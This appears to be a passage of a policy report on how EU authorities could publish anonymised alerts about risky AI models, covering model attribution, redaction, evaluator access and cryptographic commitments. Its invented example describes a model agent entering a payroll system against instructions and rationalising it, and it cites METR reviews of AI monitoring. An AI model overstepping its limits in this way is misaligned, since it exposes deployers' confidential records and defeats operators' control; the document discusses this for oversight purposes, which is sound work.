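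Paraphrasing helps less than one might expect. If a reader can pick the right family out of eight 72% of the time, the risk is about eight times EMA's threshold. This is partly because a paraphrase keeps the substance of an answer, and models differ in what they mention as well as how they phrase it. Sun and colleagues also trained their classifiers on paraphrased text, as an outsider could after noticing that the panel had paraphrased its quotations. Summaries concealed much more, but the classifier was still right nearly three times as often as chance.

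Real alerts would be harder to trace than most of these texts. In five of the six studies, the candidates came from a fixed list. Desai and colleagues used no such list, but their texts were stories, news articles and opinion pieces, which show more of a model's style than a test log does. A short quotation also reveals less than a full answer, although Sun and colleagues could identify the model about half the time from the first word or fragment of a word. The drop in accuracy to 74% that Ko and colleagues found is probably the best guide to an alert about a new model in an unfamiliar setting, and that is still high enough to be a concern.

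The methods are much worse at naming the exact version. The best detector in the study by Desai and colleagues identified the exact model for only one of 1,792 texts written by models from 2026, and the detectors tended to name an older model by the same developer. A quotation can therefore expose the provider while leaving deployers unsure whether they use the affected version.

### Traces of agents, deployers and people

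Logs of an agent's actions can identify a model even if they contain none of its prose. *Say Shibboleth* (2026) describes several such methods. One distinguishes 14 models by the actions and timings that a website records while an agent browses it. Another identifies the model family behind a hacking agent from the commands it types on a decoy computer. The exact sequence of commands in an alert about a cyberattack and the times between them are therefore indirect identifiers.

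Identifying the deployer can lead a reader to the provider. If an alert mentions "a Dutch bank's mortgage assistant", a reader who finds the assistant can question it to work out which model it uses. Pasquini and colleagues tested their eight questions on simulated applications with varied instructions and settings, so customising a chatbot may not hide its model.

The people who contributed to an alert may also be recognisable from their writing. Desai and colleagues gave Claude Fable 5.2 about 15,000 anonymous reviews written for a 2020 machine learning conference, and it named the right reviewer for 55% of them. It did much better with people who had published a lot, as many of the panel's experts have. If a passage reveals which expert wrote it, and that expert is known for testing one company's models, readers may guess that the alert is about that company. An employee who reported a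 problem in confidence has even more to lose if the alert quotes them word for word.

### Restaurant Chain A

A food poisoning case shows how a few ordinary details can together help identify an unnamed source. On 19 January 2012 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) reported on a salmonella outbreak that had made 68 people ill the previous autumn. CDC's *2012 Salmonella Outbreak Linked to Restaurant Chain A* (2012) described the source only as a "Mexican-style fast food restaurant chain", but listed the 10 states where people had fallen ill and the number of cases in each.

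Reporters compared the list of states with a map of restaurants. Food Safety News' *Mexican Chain Less a Mystery in Nationwide Outbreak* (2012) found six Mexican-style chains with branches in at least seven of the 10 states. Three of them (Chipotle, Qdoba and Taco Bell) had branches in all 10. Narrowing the candidates from six to three raised the risk of identification from 0.17 to 0.33. Chipotle and Qdoba said they were not involved, and Taco Bell did not reply. The two denials left only Taco Bell, but this was not proof, because a traveller could have eaten in one state and fallen ill in another.

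Readers had another reason to suspect Taco Bell. The CDC had used the label "Restaurant Chain A" for two outbreaks in 2010 and later acknowledged that Taco Bell was involved in both, according to Food Safety News' *Who Is Restaurant Chain A?*.

The reporters got proof through a public records request, when Oklahoma's health department sent them a document with Taco Bell's name in the title. *Taco Bell Named In Salmonella Investigation Report* (Flynn, 2012) published the name on 1 February, 13 days after CDC's report. Texas had refused to give the name, but one agency's disclosure was enough to reveal it. A provider's name would face a similar risk once the AI Office had informed the member states about an alert. They would have to keep the name confidential, but each additional copy of the full version would make a leak more likely.

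Flynn reported that CDC had seen no public health reason to name the chain. CDC's report also gave consumers no specific advice, so the list of states was more useful to reporters than to diners. Other investigators may have wanted the figures, but CDC could have shared them privately. When a detail in an alert narrows down which model or provider it could be about, the drafter can ask which reader needs that detail and for what.

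Being named also gave Taco Bell a reason to respond. After days of what the Los Angeles Times called rampant speculation, the company said the contamination had probably happened at a supplier, before the food reached any restaurant (Claims Journal, 2012). CDC had already said so in January, but that did little to help Taco Bell while the company was officially unnamed.

### When readers guess wrong

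Chipotle and Qdoba had to deny a connection to an outbreak they had nothing to do with. A New Mexico official wrongly told Food Safety News that the state had no branches of Restaurant A, which could have misled reporters further. Because Taco Bell had many branches there, Food Safety News suggested that the chain might be a different one, perhaps one with table service.

Misidentification is a separate harm from re-identification, and reducing one can increase the other. If 12 providers are equally likely, a guess has a 92% chance of being wrong, but few people would be confident enough to publish it. With two candidates, the chance is 50%, and many people would publish their guess. In the example where one of 12 providers is correctly judged five times as likely as any other, readers who blame that company will still be wrong 69% of the time. The 0.09 threshold doesn't account for misidentification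 because it measures only the chance that a guess is correct.

AI tools could make wrong guesses more common and more convincing. The three best detectors tested by Desai and colleagues attributed at least 89% of texts by two Chinese models, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3, to Anthropic's Claude, probably because their developers trained them partly on Claude's output, as Anthropic has alleged. If an alert quoted Kimi K3, thousands of readers could ask a chatbot who wrote it and get the same wrong answer.

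A classifier with a fixed list of models will misattribute text from any model that isn't on it. When Sun and colleagues left Grok out of the list, their classifier attributed 82.8% of Grok's answers to ChatGPT. An alert about a little-known provider's model is therefore likely to cast suspicion on a famous provider. A self-introduction left in a transcript could also wrongly implicate OpenAI, because Pasquini and colleagues found that several models from other developers identified themselves as ChatGPT.

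For each detail, the drafter should record how many providers it leaves as possible sources and which provider it would lead readers to blame. If a quotation from one company's model reads like another's, that is a reason to cut it, even though it hides the true source well.

After publishing an alert, the Commission would have trouble correcting a wrong guess about the provider. If it told a journalist that the alert was not about one company, the journalist could ask about others until the Commission refused to answer, which would reveal the provider. To keep the provider anonymous, the Commission would have to refuse to comment on every guess, even those it knew to be false. A wrongly accused company would have to defend itself, perhaps without knowing for certain that the alert was about another company.

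## Writing the public version

The drafter can keep each detail that points to a provider, make it less exact, replace it or delete it. Deletion is the quickest option, but it often removes evidence that vaguer wording would have kept.

### An invented alert

The provider Northmere AI and its model Corvane 4 do not exist, and the test results in this example are invented too. The full version of the alert, as the AI Office would receive it, has ten items:

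1. Provider contact: Northmere AI, regulatory affairs office, Dublin.
2. Model: Corvane 4.
3. Release date: 14 September 2026.
4. Test: The model worked as an agent maintaining a company's servers in a simulation. One file it had to read contained a password for the payroll system, which its instructions told it not to enter.
5. Number of runs: 200, in October 2026.
6. Result: The model used the password to enter the payroll system in 37 runs.
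7. Comparison: Corvane 3, Northmere's previous model, did so in 4 of 200 runs.
8. Transcript: In 29 of the 37 failed runs, the model mentioned the instruction before ignoring it. In one it wrote, "This restriction looks outdated, so I will log in to payroll and continue."
9. Severity: High. A business that lets the model manage its servers could expose confidential records.
10. Request to the AI Office: Demand Northmere's internal test logs and evaluate Corvane 4.

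Suppose again that readers could suspect any of 12 providers. The public version might look like this:

| Item | Public version | Choice and reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Provider contact | "[Contact details removed]" | Delete. They name the provider, and only the AI Office needs them. |
| 2. Model | "Model A, a general-purpose model that can work as an agent" | Replace. The description tells deployers which of their systems to check. |
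| 3. Release date | "On sale in the EU when the panel tested it" | Coarsen. All 12 providers had a model on sale. |
| 4. Test | Unchanged | Keep. Readers need it to judge the claim and to test their own models. |
| 5. Number of runs | "200, in autumn 2026" | Keep the number and coarsen the date, because a test in October hints at a September release. |
| 6. Result | "Between 10% and 25% of runs" | Coarsen. The exact score could match one published elsewhere. |
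| 7. Comparison | "Less than 5% of runs for another model" | Coarsen. "Previous model" rules out any provider that has released only one. |
| 8. Transcript | "In most failed runs, the model mentioned the instruction before ignoring it" | Replace. The model's own wording could identify it. |
| 9. Severity | Unchanged | Keep. It would be true of any provider's model. |
| 10. Request | "The panel asked the AI Office to assess the matter" | Coarsen until the provider has received any demand for its logs. |

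Removing only the names would have left the release date, the exact score and the quotation. Research on interviews suggests that this offers little protection. In *LLM Anonymization Against Agentic Re-Identification*, Li, Wen and Li (2026) started with 53 interviews whose speakers an AI agent with web search could identify. After software removed names, dates and similar details, agents could still identify 26 to 40 of the speakers, depending on the AI model used.

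The researchers' own method cut that to between 0 and 7. It finds the risky passages, writes several sets of replacements and picks the set that reveals least. If sets tie, it picks the one that loses the least useful content. The rewritten interviews kept 72% to 76% of the information the researchers wanted to preserve. An AI model leaves different traces from a person, so the method might work better or worse on an alert, but a drafter can follow the same steps.

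*Truthful Text Sanitization Guided by Inference Attacks* (Pilán, Manzanares-Salor and colleagues, 2024) describes a method that lists true replacements for a detail, from the most specific to the vaguest. An AI model tries to guess the original from each, and the method keeps the most informative replacement for which the model fails. On a standard set of test documents, this raised the risk of identification by less than one percentage point compared with deleting the details. For item 7, the list might run from "the provider's previous model" to "another model" to leaving the detail out. The drafter should use "another model" if nobody can identify Northmere from it.

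Every replacement has to be true. A false release date might not hide the provider. In *AgentDoxx*, Wen and Li (2026) found that plausible false details only halved the accuracy of AI agents trying to identify people, and several agents dismissed the contradictions as transcription errors. A false date could also point to an innocent provider, and readers who discovered it would have less reason to trust the next alert.

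Redactions should not hint at what was removed. Pilán and colleagues warn that a replacement of the same length as the original can help someone guess it, so a black bar as wide as the words "Northmere AI" is a clue. Using the same mark for every redaction, such as […], avoids this.

### What each change costs the reader

The exact result in item 6 is a failure rate of 18.5%. Because 200 runs are only a sample, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 14% to 24% (95% confidence interval). A reader who sees "between 10% and 25%" knows only that the panel counted between 20 and 50 failures, and has to allow for a true rate of 7% to 31%, a range more than twice as wide.

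For many deployers, the extra uncertainty makes no difference. If an agent meets this situation ten times a week and fails 10% of the time, it has a 65% chance of breaking into the payroll system at least once in the first week. If it fails 25% of the time, the chance is 94%. A sensible company would move the password in either case. The uncertainty matters much more to a researcher who wants to know whether the next version is slightly better.

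The drafter can recover some of the precision without changing the published range. The whole interval from 14% to 24% fits inside that range, so the drafter can truthfully write that the model's true rate is "probably between 10% and 25%", and readers no longer have to widen the range themselves.

If the drafter picks a new range for each alert, readers may guess that the real figure is near the middle. Here the middle is 17.5%, only one point from the real figure. Merger guidance from 2008, in a handbook posted by the European Commission (2021), avoids this with fixed bands. Companies preparing a public version of a merger decision replace a market share of 18.5% with "[10-20]%", and one of 7% with "[5-10]%". The panel could also adopt fixed bands, but it would need wider ones, because a failure rate is an estimate, while a market share is usually known. In this example, the band from 10%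 to 20% would exclude part of the plausible range.

Replacing the exact figures in the comparison with ranges removes more information. In the full version, Corvane 4 failed 9.25 times as often as the model before it. From "between 10% and 25%" and "less than 5%", a reader can infer only that it failed more than twice as often. Adding "9.25 times" would undo both ranges, because with 200 runs for each model, only 37 and 4 failures fit both the ratio and the ranges. "About nine times" fits 13 different pairs of counts and is almost as informative, so it belongs in the public version. The drafter also can't publish "29 of the 37 failed runs" in item 8, because it would reveal the exact number of failures.

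Suppose two of the 12 providers released a model in September 2026 and 11 released one during that year. If the alert gives the release month, a reader has a one in two chance of guessing the provider. If it gives only the year, the chance is one in 11, still just above the 0.09 threshold. Saying that the model was "on sale when the panel tested it" rules out none of the providers. But if each provider has three versions on sale, the alert could then concern any of 36 versions instead of two, and a deployer couldn't tell whether upgrading would help.

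Replacing the quotation with a description removes the most vivid evidence, and readers have to trust the panel's account of what the model did. In one respect the description is better evidence, because it covers all 37 failures instead of one that somebody chose. Two people who did not run the test could classify the transcripts separately, and the alert could report how often they agreed. If the panel wants to describe individual runs, it should pick them at random. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models already calls for providers to send the AI Office at least five random samples from each relevant evaluation.

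A pseudonym such as "Model A" has a drawback only when the panel reuses it. If the panel publishes a correction or a second finding about Corvane 4, readers need to know that both texts concern the same model, or they will count two dangerous models. But they can then also combine the clues in the two texts. If each text fits six of the 12 providers, and the details are unrelated, about three providers will fit both. The panel should therefore reuse a pseudonym only in texts that follow from the same alert.

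The pseudonym shouldn't carry any meaning either. In merger cases, the European Commission lets companies suggest a code name for a very sensitive deal before they formally notify it. For an alert, the Secretariat could draw names from a prepared list, so nobody picks one with the provider in mind.

### What should survive

Some information deserves to stay in the public version even if the drafter has to give up other details to make room for it:

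- The test method, in enough detail for a deployer to try something similar.
- The sample size. Two failures in 10 runs and 40 in 200 are both 20%, but the first is consistent with a true rate of 6% to 51% and the second with 15% to 26%.
- The baseline, meaning how often another model or a person fails the same test.
- The uncertainty, including doubts that no interval captures, such as whether the model could tell that it was in a simulation.
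- The severity of the harm if the panel is right.
- Who is exposed. Here it is businesses that let an agent manage servers, so a firm that uses the model only to draft letters can relax.
- What would prove the alert wrong.

In the invented alert, the condition for withdrawal could read: "The panel would withdraw this alert if a repeat of 200 runs produced fewer than 10 failures." Such a result would be extremely unlikely even if the true failure rate were only 14%. The AI Office could repeat the runs, but an outsider would first have to guess which model was tested.

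The full version contains neither that statement nor any discussion of uncertainty, and Article 90 does not specifically require them. The panel should add both before it votes. Otherwise the drafter would have to write them alone, and the public version would contain claims that the experts had not approved.

### Marking the gaps and giving reasons

Readers should be able to see where the drafter has changed something. Two existing sets of rules for AI companies handle this differently.

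The EU's code of practice lets providers that have signed it publish summaries of their safety frameworks and model reports, and only where publication is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks. They may remove anything that would weaken their safeguards or reveal sensitive commercial information. A summary of a model report must still include a high-level account of the risk assessment's results and of the safeguards, but the code does not require providers to show what they removed. If a summary doesn't mention a test, readers cannot tell whether the provider removed the result or never ran the test.

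California's SB 53 is stricter about redactions. A developer that redacts a safety document must describe "the character and justification of the redaction" in the published version, as far as secrecy permits, and keep the unredacted information for five years (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). Neither set of rules binds the scientific panel, but a public alert could combine the code's minimum content with the explanations of redactions that California requires.

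In the invented alert, the notes could be short:

- "Model name withheld: the suspicion is unconfirmed and the provider has not responded."
- "Exact result replaced by a range: it could identify the model."
- "Quotation replaced by a description of all failed runs: the wording could identify the model."

The notes need the same check as the rest of the text. "Withheld at the provider's request" would reveal that the provider knows about the alert, and "score on a Danish-language test removed" might narrow the possible providers to a few companies.

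Once the provider's involvement is no longer secret, the notes can also show who wanted each redaction. The European Commission's *Publication of Commission decisions adopted under Regulation (EC) No 1/2003* (2021) similarly distinguishes, in competition cases, between what companies may ask to have removed and what the Commission removes on its own initiative. Readers may reasonably be more suspicious of a redaction that the accused company asked for.

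The Commission should keep the full version, and a record of every change, until any related case is over. Five years is too short. The Commission can fine a provider up to five years after the conduct in question, but under its 2026 rules on proceedings, each investigative step restarts the five-year period, up to a normal limit of ten years. Court proceedings can extend it further. A published cryptographic commitment could later prove that nobody had altered the text.

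### When a substitute is good enough

American criminal courts have a useful test for this. When a defendant is entitled to use secret government documents at trial, the *Classified Information Procedures Act* (1980) lets the government ask the judge for permission to substitute a summary, or a statement admitting the facts that the documents would tend to prove. The judge must agree if the substitute gives the defendant "substantially the same ability to make his defense".

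This test is about what a person can do with the substitute, so a substitute can pass even if it looks quite different from the original. Zacarias Moussaoui's defence wanted to question witnesses whom the government refused to produce. The appeals court considered written summaries of their statements and held that the differences did not automatically make the summaries inadequate, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Protecting Classified Information and the Rights of Criminal Defendants* (2016). The summaries had to leave the defendant in substantially the same position as questioning the witnesses would.

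For an alert, the standard would be that a reader can do substantially the same things with the public version as with the full one. The drafter has to check this separately for each use. A developer can use either version of the invented alert to check its own model for the failure. But a company that wants to know whether to stop using Corvane 4 can't find out from the public version, however it is worded. The drafter should say so in the public version: "This alert does not let you tell whether you use the affected model. The precautions apply to all agents that manage servers."

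The American law also makes the side that wants secrecy bear the consequences. If the judge rejects the substitute and the government still refuses to disclose the material, the judge must normally dismiss the charges. If dismissal would not serve justice, the judge can do something else, such as drop some charges or decide a disputed point against the government. With an alert, a poor substitute harms deployers and the public, who had no part in the decision. The Commission should therefore decide in advance what it will do if the public version isn't good enough.

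The drafter of an alert knows too much to judge how the public version will look to a stranger, so other people have to test it. This differs from the position of a judge, who can compare the secret document with its substitute.

### Testing the draft before release

The test has two parts. One group judges whether the public version still conveys the danger, and another tries to name the model.

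The first group could be 12 experts bound by confidentiality who had no part in the alert. The European Commission may keep a standing list of independent experts for evaluating models, and it could recruit raters on similar terms. Each expert reads the public version, rates its severity and credibility from 1 to 5, and writes down what they would advise a deployer to do. They then read the full version and answer again. They read the public version first because people who have seen the full text tend not to notice what the public version leaves out. A large change in their answers in either direction is a problem, since a vague alert can sound either less serious or more serious than the facts justify.

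The second group should include journalists, researchers and AI agents with web search, all starting with only the public version. Wen and Li masked the names in a sample of interviews that AI agents had been able to trace, and at least one agent still identified the speaker in 85.3% of them. When the researchers told agents to respect privacy, 37% of the answers that withheld the name came after the agent had already found it. The drafter should therefore read the agents' search logs, which also show which phrases led them to the provider.

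The Commission should not put an unpublished alert into a commercial chatbot, because the chatbot's provider may be the company under suspicion. It can run open-weight models on its own computers instead. Two of these, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 Flash, were among the five strongest set-ups that Wen and Li tested. The models' web searches would still reach an outside company, so the Commission would need a search account that doesn't reveal who is asking.

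The table gives example pass marks and invented results for two drafts about Corvane 4. The first draft kept the quotation and called the comparison model "the provider's previous model". The second is the public version shown earlier.

| Measure | Pass mark | First draft | Second draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average difference in severity rating | At most 0.5 points | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| Average loss of credibility | At most 1 point | 0.4 | 0.8 |
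| Testers who name the right provider | At most 2 of 12 | 5 | 2 |
| Testers who name it with high confidence and a reason others can check | None | 2 | 0 |
| Testers who name the same wrong provider | At most 3 of 12 | 2 | 3 |

The second draft passes, but the changes double the loss of credibility and move some of the suspicion onto an innocent company.

The mark for confident answers is strict because one well-supported identification is enough for a newspaper story. Confident answers are also more likely to be right. In the study by Wen and Li, the six strongest set-ups with web search got 18% to 45% of all their proposed names right, but 89% to 97% of the names they proposed with high confidence.

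Twelve testers can't establish much. If they guessed at random among 12 providers, one would be right on average, and more than two would be right about 7% of the time, so a safe draft would occasionally fail. More worryingly, a draft that lets 30% of readers identify the provider would still pass a quarter of the time. With 48 testers and a limit of seven correct answers, it would pass only about 1% of the time. This assumes the testers work independently, so 48 runs of the same AI agent would not count as 48 testers.

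Testers should also be free to run the test from item 4 on any model they suspect, because outsiders will do that. If only Corvane 4 breaks into the payroll system, the drafter could withhold the exact files and instructions so that outsiders' results would vary more, but this would also make it harder for deployers to check their own systems.

### When no draft passes both parts

Sometimes every version that hides the provider is too vague to be useful. The Commission then has three options, and the best one depends on what would protect people.

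The public version can be a general advisory that doesn't mention any particular model or test. For the invented alert, it might read: "Do not leave passwords where an AI agent can read them, and give each agent access only to the systems it needs." That is enough if the same precautions work for every model, but readers would not learn that one model fails about nine times as often as another.

The Commission can wait if something is about to change, such as the provider releasing a repair or the AI Office sending its demand for documents. It should set a date for deciding again, because delay is risky when a model is already in use. At the failure rate in the test, an agent that came across an exposed password ten times a week would have an 87% chance of breaking in at least once in the first week. A short general advisory could warn people in the meantime.

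The alert can instead name the model, if the law allows. This is the right choice when the danger is serious and deployers can protect themselves only by knowing which model to stop using. Once Northmere has had a chance to respond, the named version can restore the exact figures.

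## Letting outsiders check what they cannot see

Readers of a redacted alert have to trust the people who redacted it. The panel and the Commission choose what to remove, and outsiders can't repeat the test without the model's name. Testing the draft on experts catches honest mistakes, but the Commission would choose the experts too.

Suppose the full version of the invented alert about Corvane 4 also reported that the model wrote "this is probably a simulation" in 25 of the 37 failed runs. A drafter could cut that detail because the wording might identify the model, and readers would then think the danger was better established than the panel does. Cuts could also make the danger seem smaller, if officials negotiating with Northmere preferred a public version that sounded mild. Either version could mislead readers even if every remaining sentence were true.

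The Commission can reduce this doubt by letting an independent person compare the two versions, by showing the name to a limited group, or by publishing a code that later proves the text did not change.

### An independent reader of the full version

Anthropic publishes reports arguing that its models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe, but removes some passages. Since 2025, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, has compared the public versions with private ones that include more of the text, and then published reviews.

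METR received both the redacted and unredacted drafts of Anthropic's pilot sabotage risk report. Its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) found the redactions justified on balance. For a later report on Claude Opus 4.6, METR (2026) read five passages that the public could not see. METR also wrote, in its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, that Anthropic's February 2026 report did not adequately support its conclusion that the risk was very low.

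The most useful case for judging redactions is *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 20 October 2026). In it, METR examined Anthropic's claim that its models were unlikely to cause catastrophic harm by pursuing goals nobody had intended. Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public led METR to think that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. METR still thought the risk was probably low, but mainly because of the models' limited capabilities rather than the safeguards.

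A member of the public could therefore have reached the right conclusion for the wrong reason. That would matter once Anthropic had a more capable model, because the model's safety would depend more on the monitoring.

Anthropic had the right to veto that review or redact any part of it. It did neither, and METR made only minor changes in response to Anthropic's comments. But readers can't tell from published reviews how often a company uses a veto, since the public may never hear of a review that the company blocked.

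Two weeks later, Anthropic did make large redactions to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which examines how much AI is speeding up the company's own research. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, and described the cuts as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR could still publish its main conclusions, along with a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Some redactions were hard to describe without revealing the confidential information.

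The panel could copy that table, but a copy would not settle every doubt. METR wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's were uncertain about them. An independent reader of such evidence gives an opinion, and another expert might disagree.

In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) argues that outsiders should not have to rely on such opinions. Outsiders generally have to trust that evaluators aren't lying, but they should see enough evidence to make the difficult scientific judgments themselves. That evidence also lets them judge the evaluator, which makes it harder for a company to get away with using a friendly one. Cotra, who worked on METR's investigation of the Hugging Face break-in, admits that evaluators can't publish everything, and METR did not share the prompts it used.

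Her advice is harder to follow in an alert, because the evidence may identify the model. The independent reader can still report something more specific than "the redactions do not mislead". For example, the reader could write, "The full version contains a doubt about the test that the public version omits. It makes us less confident that the model would fail in real use." Outsiders would then know what kind of evidence is missing and whether it strengthens or weakens the alert.

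Panel members who voted against an alert could check its public version against the full one. They have already read the full version and have a duty of confidentiality, so nobody new would learn the name. They also have a motive to notice exaggeration, though they may be less likely to complain that the public version is too mild. The European Ombudsman, who can inspect the Commission's confidential documents, could investigate whether it is too mild, but an inquiry could take months.

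### What the independent reader may see and publish

In autumn 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI negotiated with outside evaluators over these rights. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews, a fight* reported that both companies still wanted strict control over what evaluators could publish as late as 5 October, although both had endorsed editorial independence in September. Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all its discussions, and OpenAI said it was not seeking approval rights over full reports.

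Anthropic announced its arrangement with METR on 15 October. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), the company explained that it could not publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help malicious actors or was commercially sensitive. Instead, evaluators would get deep access and publish evidence and reasoned conclusions. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* and Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) give the main terms.

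On 16 November, OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The blogger thezvi quotes many of the terms in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. They differ between assessors, and Apollo's are the most detailed.

| | Anthropic and METR | OpenAI and its four assessors |
|---|---|---|
| Team | Six METR staff with office space at Anthropic | Apollo: six people for four months. Transluce: a six-week project |
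| Access | Roughly what Anthropic's own risk staff have, except customer data, legally privileged material and model architecture | Whatever the agreed scope of each project allows |
| Conversations with staff | Staff can share information as they would with a colleague, outside the excluded categories | Apollo must involve OpenAI before substantive talks with staff who are not pre-approved |
| Blocking publication | Anthropic has no veto | Assessors publish independently, but OpenAI can request delays. Transluce can't publish results about internal-only models |
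| Redactions | Only in narrow categories fixed in advance | Apollo: confidential information, including evidence, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable |
| Comments on redactions | METR can say whether they were justified | Apollo can explain how they affect its conclusions |

Anthropic's terms give the evaluator more freedom, at least on paper, but its newer partners get less. SecureBio, which reviews biological risks, still needs approval to publish. For METR's November assessment, Anthropic could redact any non-public information, a much broader right than the one in the table. Readers know how much was missing only because METR was allowed to tell them.

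Apollo also can't publish what employees say unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can report the refusal. So if an employee told Apollo that a redaction hid a serious failure, the public might learn only that OpenAI had declined to confirm a statement.

Critics of OpenAI's programme object mainly to its narrow scope. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, pointed out that no assessor can read the company's internal messages, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). OpenAI answered that no standards for such assessments exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships. According to thezvi, none of the four projects checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices.

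Evaluators also need time. Mother Jones, whose publisher is suing OpenAI, reports in *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) that the three researchers who investigated the Hugging Face break-in had six days on site. They left much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgment they considered significantly worse than a human researcher's. Someone who could read an alert in an hour might need weeks to check the test logs behind it.

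In all these cases the company chose its own reviewer. For an alert, the provider shouldn't choose the reviewer, and neither should the AI Office, which may have closed an alert it should have pursued. The Commission could appoint a reviewer for a fixed term before the first alert arrives, with a right to publish and a short list of permitted redactions. Everyone would then have to agree on the terms before knowing which company those terms would protect.

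### Showing the name to a limited group

An independent reader can judge whether the redactions mislead, but checking the result requires rerunning the test. The Commission could tell a few research teams which model to test. If three teams tried it and two got a failure rate within the published range, the public version could report that without naming Corvane 4. Each team should test several providers' models. Otherwise, Northmere might notice the test in its records and work out that it was under suspicion.

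Eurostat, the EU's statistical office, already shares confidential data with researchers on comparable terms. It must recognise their institution and approve the project, and they must sign a confidentiality undertaking. They can use the most sensitive data only in a secure environment, where staff check the results before release.

National authorities have a stronger legal claim to the name. If an authority cannot finish investigating a high-risk product because it lacks information about the model inside, Article 75 of the AI Act as adopted in 2024 lets it ask the AI Office for that information. The Office then has 30 days to supply whatever it considers relevant. An authority checking hospital software built on Corvane 4 might learn about the alert this way.

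Article 78 requires these authorities to keep such information confidential, but the name could still become public through national laws on access to documents, as Taco Bell's did through a records request in Oklahoma. The AI Office could let authorities read the alert on its own system so that they hold no copy.

Deployers have the greatest need to know which model an alert concerns, but telling them also carries the greatest risk of the name getting out. When a hospital asks whether the model it uses is affected, the Commission could answer only yes or no. But if there were 12 possible providers and customers of 11 of them found that they had all been told no, they would know it was the twelfth. A journalist could also identify the provider by buying a cheap subscription to each of the 12 and asking about every one. The Commission would therefore need proof that a deployer depends on the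 model, and should probably answer only organisations whose failure would endanger people.

The risk of a leak grows with the number of readers, even if each one is careful. If each has an independent 1% chance of revealing the name, the chance of at least one leak is about 10% with 10 readers, 40% with 50 and 87% with 200. Some leaks would also be accidental or caused by intruders. METR's *Updates* mention two security incidents at METR in 2026. Attackers stole a key for using public models, and later probed METR's publicly accessible systems. METR believes they reached nothing sensitive.

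Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* reports that METR's team at Anthropic works separately even from METR colleagues who collaborate with the company on other projects. Reuters reported that negotiators discussed further precautions, including having company employees watch evaluators at work and barring evaluators from working at two companies at once.

The Commission could easily require separate teams. A ban on working for two companies would have bigger drawbacks, because few organisations can test these models well and some of them, including METR, work with several developers. A reader could also profit from the name by trading shares in the provider or its investors, so the confidentiality agreement should forbid that.

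### Committing to the hidden text

Most of the public would still have to rely on someone else's account of what the full version contains. A commitment lets anyone check that the text the Commission eventually releases is the one it originally held. One sceptical programmer can do this check and publish the result, so readers don't need to do it themselves.

The method uses a hash function, a calculation that turns a text of any length into a short code. SHA-256, a widely used one, produces a code of 64 characters. The same text always gives the same code, a small change gives a completely different one, and nobody knows a practical way to find two texts with the same code. To commit to the name in the invented alert, the drafter would:

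1. Write down the exact text, including the spaces: "Model: Corvane 4".
2. Have a computer generate a long random number, called a salt.
3. Join the text and the salt, and run them through the hash function.
4. Print the resulting code in the public version, and keep the text and the salt secret.
5. Publish the text and the salt if the Commission decides to restore the name.

Anyone can then repeat the third step and compare the codes. If an official had changed "Corvane 4" to "Corvane 3" in the meantime, the codes wouldn't match.

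Without the salt, an outsider could work out the name from the code. If there were 200 candidate model names, a laptop could hash them all and find the one that matches the published code in a fraction of a second. A random 128-bit salt has about 3.4 × 10^38 possible values. At a trillion guesses a second, trying all of them with just one name would take about ten billion billion years.

An alert hashed as a single text still needs a salt, because the public version may supply most of the words. Suppose only the model's name, its release date and the number of failures are missing. With 200 possible names, 90 possible dates and the 31 numbers that fit "between 10% and 25%" of 200 runs, there are 558,000 combinations, few enough for a computer to try them all quickly.

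The drafter needs a new salt for every field, because otherwise opening the test result would reveal the salt for the name. All salts should also have the same length. Otherwise, a dishonest official could claim that "Corvane 4" followed by a salt beginning with 2 was really "Corvane 42" followed by a shorter salt.

### Opening one field at a time

If the Commission makes a single commitment to the whole alert, it has to publish the whole alert to prove that any part is genuine. With a separate commitment for each of the ten fields, it could reveal the exact test result and keep the provider and model hidden. Each commitment should also cover the alert's number and the field's name, so that nobody can pass off a result from one alert as belonging to another. Before revealing any field, the drafter has to recount the remaining providers.

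When there are many fields, a Merkle tree reduces them to one published code. The drafter hashes the fields' codes in pairs, then hashes the results in pairs, until a single code is left. A change to any field would alter this final code. To open one field out of eight, the Commission would publish that field, its salt and three other codes from the tree. Readers can then recalculate the final code from these.

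This would save little work with ten items, but the panel could use it for all 200 test transcripts. The panel would publish the final code with the alert, and the numbers in a later public lottery would select 20 transcripts for the independent reader to check. The panel could not replace a transcript after the draw. If the panel had misclassified 20 of the 200, the sample would include at least one of them 89% of the time. The transcripts should stay secret.

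Readers may also want proof that the words are the panel's own. An ordinary digital signature fails if a single character changes, so it would fail when the drafter deleted the name. Cryptographers developed redactable signatures in the early 2000s to solve this problem. The panel would sign the full version, and the drafter could delete permitted parts while the signature on the rest stayed valid.

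These signatures allow deletions but not rewording. "Between 10% and 25% of runs" does not appear in the full version of the invented alert, so the panel's signature would not cover it. The panel would have to sign a text containing both the exact result and the range, and the drafter would then delete the exact result. This way, the experts would also have voted on the public wording.

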